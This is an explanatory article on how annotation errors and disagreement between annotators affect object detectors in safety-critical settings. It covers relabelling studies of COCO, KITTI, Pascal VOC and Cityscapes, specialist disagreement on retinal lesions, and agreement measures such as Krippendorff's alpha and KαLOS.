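# Annotation quality and the reliability of safety-critical computer vision

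## What is annotation, and why treat it as a setting of training?

Object detection is the task of finding and naming the objects in an image, such as pedestrians and bicycles. Most detectors learn it from images that people have labelled. An annotation, or label, is what a person or a program records about an image, typically a rectangle around an object and the object's class. Researchers use "ground truth" to mean the annotations they treat as correct in training and testing. These annotations can still be wrong, and two careful people will often label the same street differently. Although engineers mostly take the labels as given and work on the model, a team also decides how to label, much as it decides how large a model to train. It is therefore possible to change how images are labelled and study the effect on the detector.

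### From the street to the detector

Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, describe the whole process from camera to detector. They mounted a two-megapixel camera behind the windscreen of a car, drove through 31 cities in 12 European countries and recorded 53 hours of video. They kept one frame every four seconds, which left about 47,300 images.

Suppose one of these images shows a woman at the kerb, a man half hidden behind a parked van, a cyclist, and a few figures far down the road. The annotator draws a bounding box around each person, meaning the smallest upright rectangle that contains the whole object. For the man behind the van, the annotator guesses where his feet are, boxes the full body and records roughly how much of it is hidden. The cyclist gets two boxes, one for the rider and one for the bicycle. Figures less than 20 pixels tall go into an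 ignore region, where a detection is neither rewarded nor penalised. Braun and colleagues wanted the sides of each box to be accurate within two pixels, and a separate team checked the work and returned it where necessary. Instructions like these, on which objects to mark, how tightly to box them and which classes to assign, are the dataset's labelling rules.

A mask records more than a box because it traces the object's outline, marking which pixels belong to the object. It also takes much longer to draw. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), annotators outlined everything in a street scene with polygons in 30 classes, and drawing and checking took more than an hour and a half per image. For *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset recorded partly in poor visibility, the average time ranged from 3 hours for an easy scene to 8 hours 40 minutes for the hardest.

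The team then splits the labelled images. Braun and colleagues put 60% into a training set, from which the model learns; 10% into a validation set, used to choose between versions of the model; and 30% into a test set, used for the final score. They cut the recordings only where the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that a pedestrian waiting at a red light would not appear on both sides of a cut.

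During training the detector predicts boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The training loss measures how far the predictions lie from the annotations. In a typical detector it has two parts:

loss = class loss + λ × box loss

The class loss grows when the detector gives a low probability to the annotated class. The box loss grows with the distance between the predicted and annotated sides, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the step on further images. Braun and colleagues ran 270,000 such steps for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The loss measures the detector's error against the labels, even where they don't match what was on the street. If the annotator overlooked the man behind the van, his patch of the image can serve as an example of background, and detecting him then raises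 the loss.

### Scoring a detector

To score a trained detector, engineers compare its predictions with the annotations of the test images. The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that two boxes share / area that they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, boxes that do not touch an IoU of 0. A prediction is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with an annotated box of the same class reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Each annotated box can match only one prediction. Any other prediction is a false positive (FP), and an annotated box without a match is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

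precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Both depend on how confident a prediction has to be before it counts. Raising this cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. The area under the curve of precision against recall across all cut-offs is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the two usual versions: mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Pedestrian-detection researchers often report a miss rate instead, where lower is better. It is 1 minus recall, averaged over several false-alarm rates.

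Small annotation errors affect these scores more when the object is small. If an annotator draws a box 3 pixels too wide and 3 pixels too tall around a square object 15 pixels wide, the box covers 324 pixels instead of 225, and its IoU with the true box is 225/324, or 0.69. The same error on a 100-pixel square gives an IoU of 10,000/10,609, or 0.94. If a detector then predicts the true box for each object, its prediction for the small object fails against the annotator's label at six of the ten thresholds in mAP@50:95, and each failure adds both a false positive and a false negative. Its prediction for the large object fails only at 0.95.

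Annotation errors of less than a pixel can matter, as Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung showed in *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?* They used COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with objects in 80 classes, which records the edges of its boxes to fractions of a pixel. They rounded each box outwards to whole pixels, as a flawless annotator working on the pixel grid would, then scored a hypothetical detector that output the original boxes against the rounded ones. Its mAP@50:95 stayed at 100 on large objects but fell to 82.4 on small ones, with an area below 32 × 32 pixels. At the 0.95 threshold alone, its score on small objects fell to 13.6.

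Objects in road images often look small because they are far away. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, present a dataset of paired thermal and ordinary images from around Grenoble. They use US requirements for automatic emergency braking at about 100 km/h to derive a distance of 50 metres at which a car must detect a person. At that distance, an adult is 29 or 41 pixels tall, depending on which of their two thermal cameras took the image, and a small child is 17 or 23. A box 17 pixels tall might be 7 wide, and the 3-pixel slip would reduce its IoU to about 0.6.

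### How and why labels differ

Label variation is any difference between annotations of the same image. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, sort it into five kinds, which in a street scene look like this:

- A missed object: nobody boxes the man behind the van. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found this to be the main kind of error in four well-known datasets.
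- An extra object: a box around a shop-window mannequin, or around nothing at all.
- A wrong class: a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian.
- A poor box: one that cuts off the feet or takes in a stretch of pavement.
- Merged or split objects: one box around a couple walking arm in arm, where another annotator would draw two.

The same difference between annotations can have different causes. It is a label error if one of the annotations is wrong under the dataset's own rules, for example if the rules ask for every person above 20 pixels and the annotator missed one who is 60 pixels tall. Better annotator training and clearer guidelines reduce errors, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out for text labelling, but they cannot remove real ambiguity.

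Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, trace the ambiguity of pedestrians to two sources, the image and the definition of the class. A dark blur at the end of the street may or may not be a person, and even an expert can't tell from that frame. The definition is ambiguous when a cyclist sits on the saddle at a red light, because pedestrians walk or stand and riders ride. Annotators commonly label anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, but they can't apply that rule when a parked car hides the feet. The team can add a rule for hidden feet, though Schwirten and colleagues warn that a long guide itself causes errors because annotators can no longer remember all of it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues against even the word "disagreement" for plausible differences, because it implies that the views can't all be valid.

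Annotators can also differ because they follow different rules. According to *CrowdHuman* (2018), boxes around people in the driving dataset KITTI cover the full body, while those in COCO cover only the visible part. If the van hides the lower half of the man, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.5, and each is correct under its own rule. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) added a second ground truth, based on the full-body rule, to the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images, whose masks cover only what is visible. Annotators drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the middle of the feet, and software turned the line into a full-body box whose width was always 0.41 of its height.

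Annotation rules can also change within a single project. In the first phase of labelling for the Grenoble dataset, experts marked objects as small as 4 pixels tall, but only in some of the images. Arbez and colleagues judged that this inconsistency could make evaluation unreliable, so they removed every box under 10 pixels from the version they use.

In practice, the causes are hard to distinguish. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements over names in text into ambiguity, changed guidelines and annotator error, and the assessors had most trouble telling ambiguity from error. Ambiguity and error also tend to occur together. In the statistical model of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to have a wrong label, although part of this link arises because the paper used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

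Whatever its cause, variation can be random or systematic. Random variation has no preferred direction. One box may sit two pixels too far left and another two pixels too far right, so the errors roughly cancel over many boxes. Systematic variation repeats in the same direction, so if every annotator leaves a margin around the object, adding more images does not remove the margin. Researchers who treat label errors as a statistical process, with a rate and a pattern, call them label noise, and the pattern often matters as much as the rate. Real datasets contain both kinds of variation. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues compared hand-drawn boxes in PASCAL VOC, an older dataset of everyday photographs, with boxes computed from its masks. The positions of the hand-drawn corners varied widely but tended outwards, with 88% of the bottom-right corners on or beyond the corner of the computed box.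 Some of this tendency probably comes from annotators guessing at hidden parts of an object, so it may partly reflect a difference in rules as well as slips.

### Labelling as a meta-parameter

A meta-parameter is a choice that shapes the model but is fixed by the team before training, not learned from the data. Common examples are learning rate and model size, which practitioners usually call hyperparameters. Labelling rules also fit this definition. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst account for them by placing a "zeroth" phase, problem specification, before building the dataset, developing the model and evaluating it.

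Researchers in pedestrian detection were already tabulating labelling choices alongside engineering ones. Zhang and colleagues list the changes that reduced Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 21.0% to 10.3% on Caltech, an older benchmark. Enlarging the input images lowered the miss rate by 3.7 points, a different optimiser by 1.7, and respecting the ignore regions, which annotators had to draw first, by 1.3. Braun and colleagues have a table of training settings with columns for the height of the people used for training, how much of them may be hidden, and whether to enlarge the image. Like many hyperparameters, the limit on hidden area involves a trade-off. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with nothing else changed, lowered the miss rate on heavily occluded people from 52.0% to 33.9% but increased it on the standard test from 7.3% to 8.1%.

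A team has to settle at least five such things.

- The minimum size of an object. Arbez and colleagues chose 10 pixels and Braun and colleagues 20, while CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, mostly copied from those of PASCAL VOC, leave very small objects to the annotator's discretion. Like the resolution of the input, this helps decide how distant an object the detector can learn to find.
- The treatment of occlusion: whether to box the full body or the visible part, and how little may show before the annotator skips the object.
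- The number of annotators. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on the class of each object. More opinions average out random slips at a higher price, rather as a larger batch of images steadies each training step.
- Aggregation, the way to combine those opinions. A majority vote gives a single class. A soft label keeps the votes as a probability for each class, which changes the target that the loss aims at.
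- Review: who checks the labels, and how many times the work goes back.

All of these draw on one budget, just as hyperparameters draw on the same computing time. Cityscapes provides fine labels for 5,000 images and coarse labels for another 20,000, which took under seven minutes per image.

Annotation differs from other training settings in two ways. Annotators have to interpret a written rule, whereas a learning rate of 0.001 is the same on every machine. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst therefore distinguish the guideline from the convention that annotators actually follow. Trying a different rule also takes a lot of work. The 2,500 images of *MUSES* took 11,827 hours to label, and a new rule about what to outline could require going back over all of them.

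The most serious difference is that changing a labelling rule usually changes the validation labels too. A team tunes an ordinary hyperparameter by training several models and keeping the one with the best validation score, which is a fair comparison because the labels stay the same. Braun and colleagues scored the same pedestrian detector under two rules, and its miss rate was 9.4% when detected cyclists did not count against it and 11.0% when they did. Schwirten and colleagues removed the most ambiguous people from their test set, and every score improved for both of their detectors, including the one trained on all the data. A team that tuned its minimum height this way could keep improving the score by raising the minimum, because the hard cases would drop out of the test.

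To avoid this, researchers can hold the test labels fixed and vary only the training labels. Braun and colleagues could do so with their limit on hidden area because the annotators had marked people at every level of occlusion and recorded the level, which allowed filtering afterwards. Someone still has to choose the fixed labels based on what the system is for, because that choice can't be made from a validation score. A small child 50 metres away is about 17 pixels tall in images from the wider-angled of the two Grenoble cameras. A 20-pixel minimum would put that child in an ignore region, so a detector could miss every such child without lowering its test score.

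## How often are labels wrong or disputed?

To count the errors in a set of labels, researchers must compare it with a second set, which will contain errors too. In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published such a comparison for COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes. Their annotators found 60% more objects in KITTI than the original labels contain, 40% more in COCO, 8.6% more in Pascal VOC and 5.1% more in Cityscapes. Only some of these omissions are errors, because many of the extra objects are tiny or lie in areas that the original annotators deliberately skipped.

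### Labelling four datasets again

Penquitt and colleagues paid a crowdsourcing company in India for 5,000 hours of work and split the job into three simple tasks:

1. Finding objects. An annotator looks at one image for one class, such as bicycles, and puts a point on every bicycle that has no point yet. Three annotators do this in turn, with instructions to mark anything they are unsure about.
2. Drawing boxes. One annotator draws a tight box around the object at each point, and a second checks or corrects it.
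3. Voting on the class. At least 11 annotators see the box together with the class from the first task. They confirm the class, choose another or answer "can't solve". If nine vote for "car" and two for "van", the soft label is 0.82 car and 0.18 van.

Unclear objects went through further rounds of voting, and experts removed duplicate boxes. The new totals include only objects for which one class had a probability above 0.5.

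The totals don't show how much the changes varied by class. In COCO, the team relabelled the 5,000 validation images. The number of carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and books from 1,161 to 3,218, mostly because the new annotators boxed every item in a pile or on a shelf. The number of televisions fell from 288 to 172. The small increase in Cityscapes is partly due to the method. In the training images, annotators saw the original boxes and could only add to them. They labelled the validation images from scratch, and there the number of bicycles rose by 59% and the number of cars fell by 13% because some of the original cars did not get enough votes.

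Penquitt and colleagues then compared the old and new boxes and sorted the differences into three kinds:

- Missing: the new box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box.
- Misaligned: the new box has no match, but overlaps an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Misclassified: the two boxes have an IoU above 0.7 but different classes.

They counted each kind under two settings. The broad one includes objects of any size with a class probability of at least 0.5. The strict one includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8. The table gives each count as a percentage of the original number of objects, with the broad setting first.

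| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Missing | Misaligned | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

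Missing objects are the most common kind of error in all four datasets under the broad setting. Under the strict setting, misaligned boxes are more common than missing objects in every dataset except Cityscapes. The distinction between the two is somewhat arbitrary. If the original annotators overlooked a pedestrian who stands partly behind a labelled one, the new box may overlap the labelled pedestrian's box enough for the error to count as a misaligned box instead of a missing object.

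### What counts as a missing object?

The rate of missing labels in KITTI depends heavily on which objects are counted. Missing objects fall from 57.4% of the original count to 2.4% under the strict setting, almost entirely because of the height limit. A 40-pixel limit without the higher probability leaves 3.0%, while raising the probability to 0.8 without a height limit leaves 33.1%. The 2.4% figure is too low for tall objects because it divides the number of tall missing objects by the number of original objects of every size.

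The location of the objects matters too. KITTI's original annotators had marked some areas as "don't care" regions, in which they did not label individual objects. About 71% of the missing objects lie in these regions. Leaving them out gives much lower figures, again as a share of all original objects:

| Objects counted as missing in KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
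| Any height, probability at least 0.5 | 57.4% | 16.8% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, probability at least 0.5 | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8 | 2.4% | 1.0% |

COCO has a similar complication because its original annotators could draw a single "crowd" box around a dense group, while the new annotators boxed each member separately. Many of those people and animals therefore count as missing from the original labels.

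A missing label is an error only if the annotation rules required it. Penquitt and colleagues closely followed the official guidelines for Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They had no explicit guidelines for COCO and KITTI, so they wrote their own after inspecting the original labels. We therefore can't say exactly how many of the added objects the original annotators should have boxed. The figures for Pascal VOC and Cityscapes are probably closer to true error rates, although group labels may explain some of the missing bicycles in Cityscapes.

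Errors found under the strict setting are more certain, but that setting isn't always more useful. Its 40-pixel limit would exclude adults 50 metres away in some of the Grenoble images, and a team building an emergency brake needs to know when such people are unlabelled, even if the dataset's rules allowed it.

### How good are the new labels?

Three experts checked a sample of 600 images from each dataset, except Cityscapes, where they checked all 500 validation images, and counted the visible objects missing from each set of labels. The original labels missed 41.5% of the objects in KITTI, 18.6% in Pascal VOC, 13.1% in COCO and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels, though produced by a process designed to find every object, still missed 11.6%, 9.3%, 6.1% and 3.8%, in the same order.

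The figure for COCO doesn't fit well with the earlier comparison, in which missing objects made up almost a third of the new total. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, whereas the new labels average 10.3. This suggests that the experts were less inclined to count every carrot in a pile, though the choice of images may also explain some of the difference.

The new labels missed some real objects that the original labels had included. Reviewers examined the boxes that appeared only in the original labels and judged that about two thirds of those in COCO and 95% of those in Pascal VOC marked real objects.

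Wrong classes were rare. An expert examined 200 original labels from each dataset and found between one and six that were definitely wrong. However, the class votes in the new labels are biased, because annotators tend to accept a class that the software suggests. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class got 90% of the votes on average, compared with 73% when other annotators labelled the same objects without a suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues adjusted the votes, which removed a little over half of this gap. They found no such bias in KITTI, perhaps because a car is easier to recognise than a particular piece of cutlery.

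### Disagreement among specialists

Annotators with more expertise can disagree even more if the task is hard. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors assess the damage by looking for small lesions in photographs of the eye. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior retina specialists to outline four types of lesion in the same 51 photographs. Their only instructions were a list of the types.

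On average, 38% of the lesions that a specialist marked were missing from both of the other sets of labels. Two markings counted as the same lesion if they shared a single pixel, so careless outlines do not explain the disagreement. When two specialists marked the same lesion, their outlines had an average IoU of only 0.47.

Agreement depended heavily on the type of lesion. All three specialists found 57% of the hard exudates, which are bright deposits, but only 35% of the haemorrhages and 10% of the microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels. Some of the disagreement was about which type a lesion was, because haemorrhages and microaneurysms both look like red dots. Half of each specialist's microaneurysms were haemorrhages according to at least one colleague. When Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues merged the two types, all three specialists had found 52% of the lesions.

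The specialists also had different habits. One marked as many lesions as the other two combined, and about four times as many haemorrhages as either of them. According to interviews, this specialist had used the contrast enhancement more often. Many outlines were exactly 10 pixels wide because that was the default brush size. Some supposed microaneurysms were dust on the camera lens, which appeared in the same place in photographs of different patients. These causes are avoidable, but when two of the specialists reviewed disputed red lesions together, they still could not agree on the classes.

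These numbers are probably near the upper end of the disagreement to expect from specialists. Most of the photographs showed mild disease, in which the more serious lesions are harder to identify, and clear instructions might have reduced the differences. Because the study used only 51 images and three specialists, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also compared the new markings with those the same specialists had made about two years earlier. This rough check suggests that specialists differ from their own earlier work about as much as from each other.

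Specialists who label images differently can still make similar decisions. Applying the official grading rules to the lesions one specialist outlined would have overstated the severity in 32 of the 51 images, while applying them to another's outlines would have understated it in nine. Yet the specialists agreed closely when they graded the photographs by eye. They seem to rely on more than the lesion counts in the rules, an advantage that a model would lack if it learned from the outlines and then applied the rules.

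### What poor visibility does

In the retinal study, nobody knew for certain which lesions were real. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using a dataset with photographs of the same objects in clear and cloudy water. The dataset's creators had outlined the objects in the clear images and copied the outlines to the cloudy ones. For the study, 104 volunteers, most with no experience of image annotation, each outlined "objects of interest" in three images. The images came from five scenes at three levels of cloudiness, and each image received 11 to 36 sets of annotations.

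The volunteers disagreed even in clear water. Of the 79 who saw a clear image, 12 outlined the Lego baseboard under the objects, and four others outlined some of the screws that held it down. One person outlined only the largest rock, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. They also disagreed about whether to leave out the hole in a mug's handle and whether a shell stuck to a rock was a separate object. All of these people could see the objects but understood the task differently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had deliberately kept the instructions vague to avoid revealing what was in the murky images.

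Cloudy water added other errors. At the middle level of cloudiness, some volunteers split one object into several, for example by outlining each bright patch on a rock. At the highest level, they missed many objects, especially dark ones and those further from the camera. Combining everyone's outlines recovered all the objects in the clear images, because the volunteers rarely all missed the same one. It worked less well in murky water, where nearly all of them missed the same objects. A majority vote of either 11 or 36 people can't correct this kind of systematic error.

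The volunteers were also poor judges of their own accuracy. They rated their confidence in each outline from 0 to 100%, and these ratings were only weakly related to accuracy at the two clearer levels and unrelated at the murkiest. Volunteers who began with the murkiest image averaged about 55% confidence in their outlines of it. Those who had already seen clearer images drew more accurate outlines but averaged about 30%, apparently because knowing what might be in the water made them more aware of what they could not see.

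Results from volunteers and five artificial scenes can't provide an error rate for professional annotators labeling foggy street scenes. But fog and darkness could plausibly have the same effect, causing annotators to overlook the same distant pedestrians. Their agreement would then make the labels seem more accurate than they are.

### Causes in the car industry

In industry, labels pass through several companies before they reach a detector. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation company. From 19 interviews they derived 18 types of error:

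| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; missing edge cases; selection bias; poorly synchronised or calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; box errors; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors due to bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators unaware of the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; no common standards; mismatched labels across sensors |

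Most of these are process weaknesses that lead to bad labels, and several overlap. "Insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions", for example, are hard to separate. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list reflects what experts talk about most. It contains no error rates, but it is still useful for tracing how differences between annotations arise.

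Vague instructions came up often. One project asked annotators to label "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, and the annotators interpreted it differently. In another, the instructions were at first unclear about what to do when visibility was poor. Length was also a complaint. An expert at the annotation company said that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines".

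Hand-offs between companies make this worse. A carmaker tells a supplier what it needs, and the supplier may pass the work on to an annotation company. According to one researcher, the instructions can be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators, who often don't know what the labels are for. Annotators told a machine-learning expert that they could do better work if they knew. Rules written for one country may also not suit another. One team used a list of classes from the United States that had no class for trams.

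Saeeda and colleagues name fatigue as a cause of wrong classes, poor boxes and missing attributes, but their interviewees seldom mentioned it. The retinal and underwater studies did not measure it. Fatigue may well contribute to errors, since people who label thousands of similar objects can lose concentration, but there is much less evidence for it here than for poor visibility or unclear rules.

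Time and money affect how many errors remain. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same interviews, reports that a team under pressure reduced its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. One expert estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time. If a client asks for a new property to be labelled halfway through, the annotation company has to send finished batches back for correction. If nobody records which version of the rules applied to which batch, a reviewer who later finds two different labels for the same kind of object cannot tell whether an annotator made a mistake or the rule had changed.

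## How is agreement between annotators measured?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two people give the same label. This percentage can be very high even if they never agree on anything important. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a text of over 19,000 words in which only about 200 belong to the phrases the annotators are looking for. If two annotators each mark 200 different words, they still agree on 98% of the text, because both leave most of it unmarked.

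Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that percent agreement also depends on the number of classes. Two people who choose at random between two equally common classes agree half the time, but with ten equally common classes they agree only a tenth of the time. A score of 60% is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much agreement chance would produce.

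### Correcting for chance

Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from research on the content of newspapers and other media, makes this correction:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is how often two people's labels for the same item differ. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels given, across all items, differ. Alpha is 1 if people always agree, 0 if they disagree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they disagree more often.

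*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. They used one class 14 times and the other 6 times, so two labels drawn at random from these 20 would differ 44% of the time. The two people differed only slightly less often, 40% of the time, so alpha is only 0.095. For the two annotators who marked different words in Artstein's example, alpha would be about −0.01.

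Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha partly because it works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It can also count small disagreements less than large ones. In their example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.76 with this adjustment and 0.48 without it. They recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the ratings to estimate how much it might vary, which gave a 95% range of 0.71 to 0.81. That range, from only 40 articles, is wide enough to matter, so a team that measures agreement on a few dozen images should report a range too.

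Researchers judge alpha against thresholds set by convention. According to Artstein, researchers who label text usually accept values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept lower ones. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues, 2019), an early use of alpha for object detection, gives 0.67 as the benchmark for good agreement.

### Which boxes mark the same object?

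Alpha requires a list of items that everyone judged, but detection has no such list because each annotator decides which objects exist. Researchers have to decide which of two annotators' boxes mark the same object before they can check whether the annotators agree that it is a pedestrian. Nassar and colleagues avoided this step by comparing pixels, but that comparison doesn't capture how many objects each person saw. If one annotator draws a single box around two pedestrians and another draws two adjoining boxes, nearly all the pixels match.

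*KαLOS finds Consensus*, by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (March 2026), presents KαLOS (Krippendorff's α Localization Object Sensing), a four-step method that matches the boxes before applying alpha. Their earlier work, *Label Convergence*, estimated how far disagreement limits a detector's score.

The first is to calibrate a distance threshold beyond which two boxes can't count as the same object. The usual distance is 1 − IoU. The software measures this distance between boxes that different people drew on the same image, and between boxes from different images, which can overlap only by coincidence. The threshold is the distance at which a pair is equally likely to come from either group.

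Next, the software matches the boxes by discarding every pair beyond the threshold, then repeatedly picking the best remaining pair. It ranks pairs with the same class ahead of pairs with different classes, and within each group it ranks pairs with a higher IoU first. Class matters when boxes coincide, as in one photograph where two annotators had each labelled the same animal twice, as a cow and as a calf, and it was impossible to tell from overlap alone which of the four boxes belonged together.

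The third step is to write the result as a table, with a row for each annotator and a column for each object that anyone found. If an annotator worked on the image but did not box the object, the software enters a vote for "no object" in that cell. It leaves the cell empty only if the annotator's task did not include that image or class.

Finally, the software calculates alpha for each image and averages the results over the dataset.

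### A worked example

Suppose two annotators label an image of a busy street. They agree on six pedestrians and two cyclists, but each of two other pedestrians has a box from only one annotator.

| Number of objects | One annotator | The other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 2 | cyclist | cyclist |
| 2 | pedestrian | no object |

They agree on 8 of 10 objects, so raw agreement is 80% and the observed disagreement is 0.20. The bag holds 20 votes: 14 for "pedestrian", 4 for "cyclist" and 2 for "no object". The probability of drawing two different votes is

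1 − (14 × 13 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 1 − 196/380 = 0.484

and therefore

α = 1 − 0.20/0.484 = 0.59

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst would call this moderate agreement, a label they use for values from 0.4 to 0.6. If the software left those two cells empty instead of filling them with "no object" votes, it would ignore both disputed pedestrians and alpha would be 1.

Cohen's kappa, a well-known alternative to alpha, calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, whereas alpha uses the annotators' pooled labels. In this example, kappa is 0.565 if each annotator missed one of the two pedestrians and 0.583 if the same annotator missed both, while alpha is the same in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object that a consistent bias can raise kappa in this way.

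Alpha also has a serious weakness when an image contains only one class. Without the two cyclists, the annotators would agree on six pedestrians out of eight, or 75%, yet alpha would fall from 0.59 to −0.07. Nearly every vote would then be for "pedestrian", so the formula would attribute the agreement to chance. That seems wrong, since two people are unlikely to box the same distant figure by accident. With two annotators and one class, a single missed object brings alpha down to 0, however many others they agree on. Many street images contain only pedestrians, so a low average alpha may come from a few misses.

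Averaging over images can also raise the score. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst count an image that every annotator leaves empty as perfect agreement, which makes sense for a healthy patient's X-ray. But if annotators leave 90 of 100 road images empty and the other ten average an alpha of 0.2, the dataset scores 0.92.

### Small objects need a different threshold

The calibration gives very different thresholds for small and large objects. In LVIS, a dataset of everyday photographs, boxes around large objects need an IoU of at least 0.51 to count as a match, but boxes around small objects need only 0.02. A team that applies the overall threshold of 0.35 to every object will reject many genuine matches between small boxes and accept some coincidental overlaps between large ones. For chest X-rays, where radiologists often box quite different areas, the overall threshold is below 0.01.

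Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst attribute this to IoU rather than KαLOS, and note that users can replace IoU with a distance that depends less on size. If they keep IoU, a low score for distant pedestrians may be partly due to the threshold.

### Testing KαLOS with artificial annotators

To check a measure of agreement, researchers would need to already know how much the annotators really agreed, which is the very thing they are trying to measure. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst avoided this problem by simulating annotators. Their software alters a set of real labels in a fixed order: it adds and removes objects, splits and merges them, changes some classes, and shifts and resizes the remaining boxes.

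The rate and size of these changes were based on differences between real annotators in LVIS, the chest X-rays and TexBiG, a dataset of historical documents. These annotators shifted boxes horizontally or vertically more often than diagonally, and they disagreed more about whether small objects were present. Most earlier simulations had spread such errors evenly.

The software tracks which original each altered box came from, so it can check the matching step. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compared four ways of matching. With each, at least 97% of the matches were right, and the main failure was missing matches. Repeatedly taking the best remaining pair missed the fewest, so they made it the default. When they increased the noise, alpha fell steadily.

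This is good evidence that the score responds sensibly to the kinds of disagreement in those three datasets. It is weaker evidence for street scenes in fog, because the artificial errors mostly don't depend on what is in the image. For example, the simulation is no more likely to omit a pedestrian behind a van than one of the same size in plain view. The simulated class errors are also only roughly realistic. The software swaps classes that an image model scores as similar, but in LVIS this similarity had an absolute correlation of only 0.135 with real annotators' confusions.

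When Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst held the noise constant and added annotators, the average agreement score rose, mostly up to about six or eight people. They present this as the benefit of a larger group, but Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a measure of agreement should not depend on the number of annotators. One dataset's score from two annotators is therefore not directly comparable with another's score from five.

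### Finding the source of disagreement

KαLOS is probably more useful for finding problems within one dataset. The annotators of TexBiG, who outlined parts of each page, reached an alpha of 0.91. When Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst raised the IoU needed for a match from 0.5 to 0.9, alpha fell to 0.35, so the annotators agreed on what was on the page but not on the exact edges of each part. Alpha was 0.99 for headers and only 0.45 for equations, which suggests the rules for equations need improving.

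Researchers can also remove one annotator and recalculate alpha, a test that Nassar and colleagues introduced. In TexBiG, one person's labels raised the score by 0.04 and another's lowered it by 0.02. A lower score is a reason to talk to the annotator, but it doesn't prove that the annotator is wrong. The retina specialist who marked as many lesions as two colleagues combined might lower the score by being more careful than they were.

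When four radiologists outlined lung nodules in CT scans, alpha was only 0.37. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst attribute this to the ambiguity of medical images. But nodules are the only class, and alpha is weak with a single class, which probably explains part of the low score.

### The Dice score for masks

Medical researchers usually compare two masks with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of one mask + area of the other)

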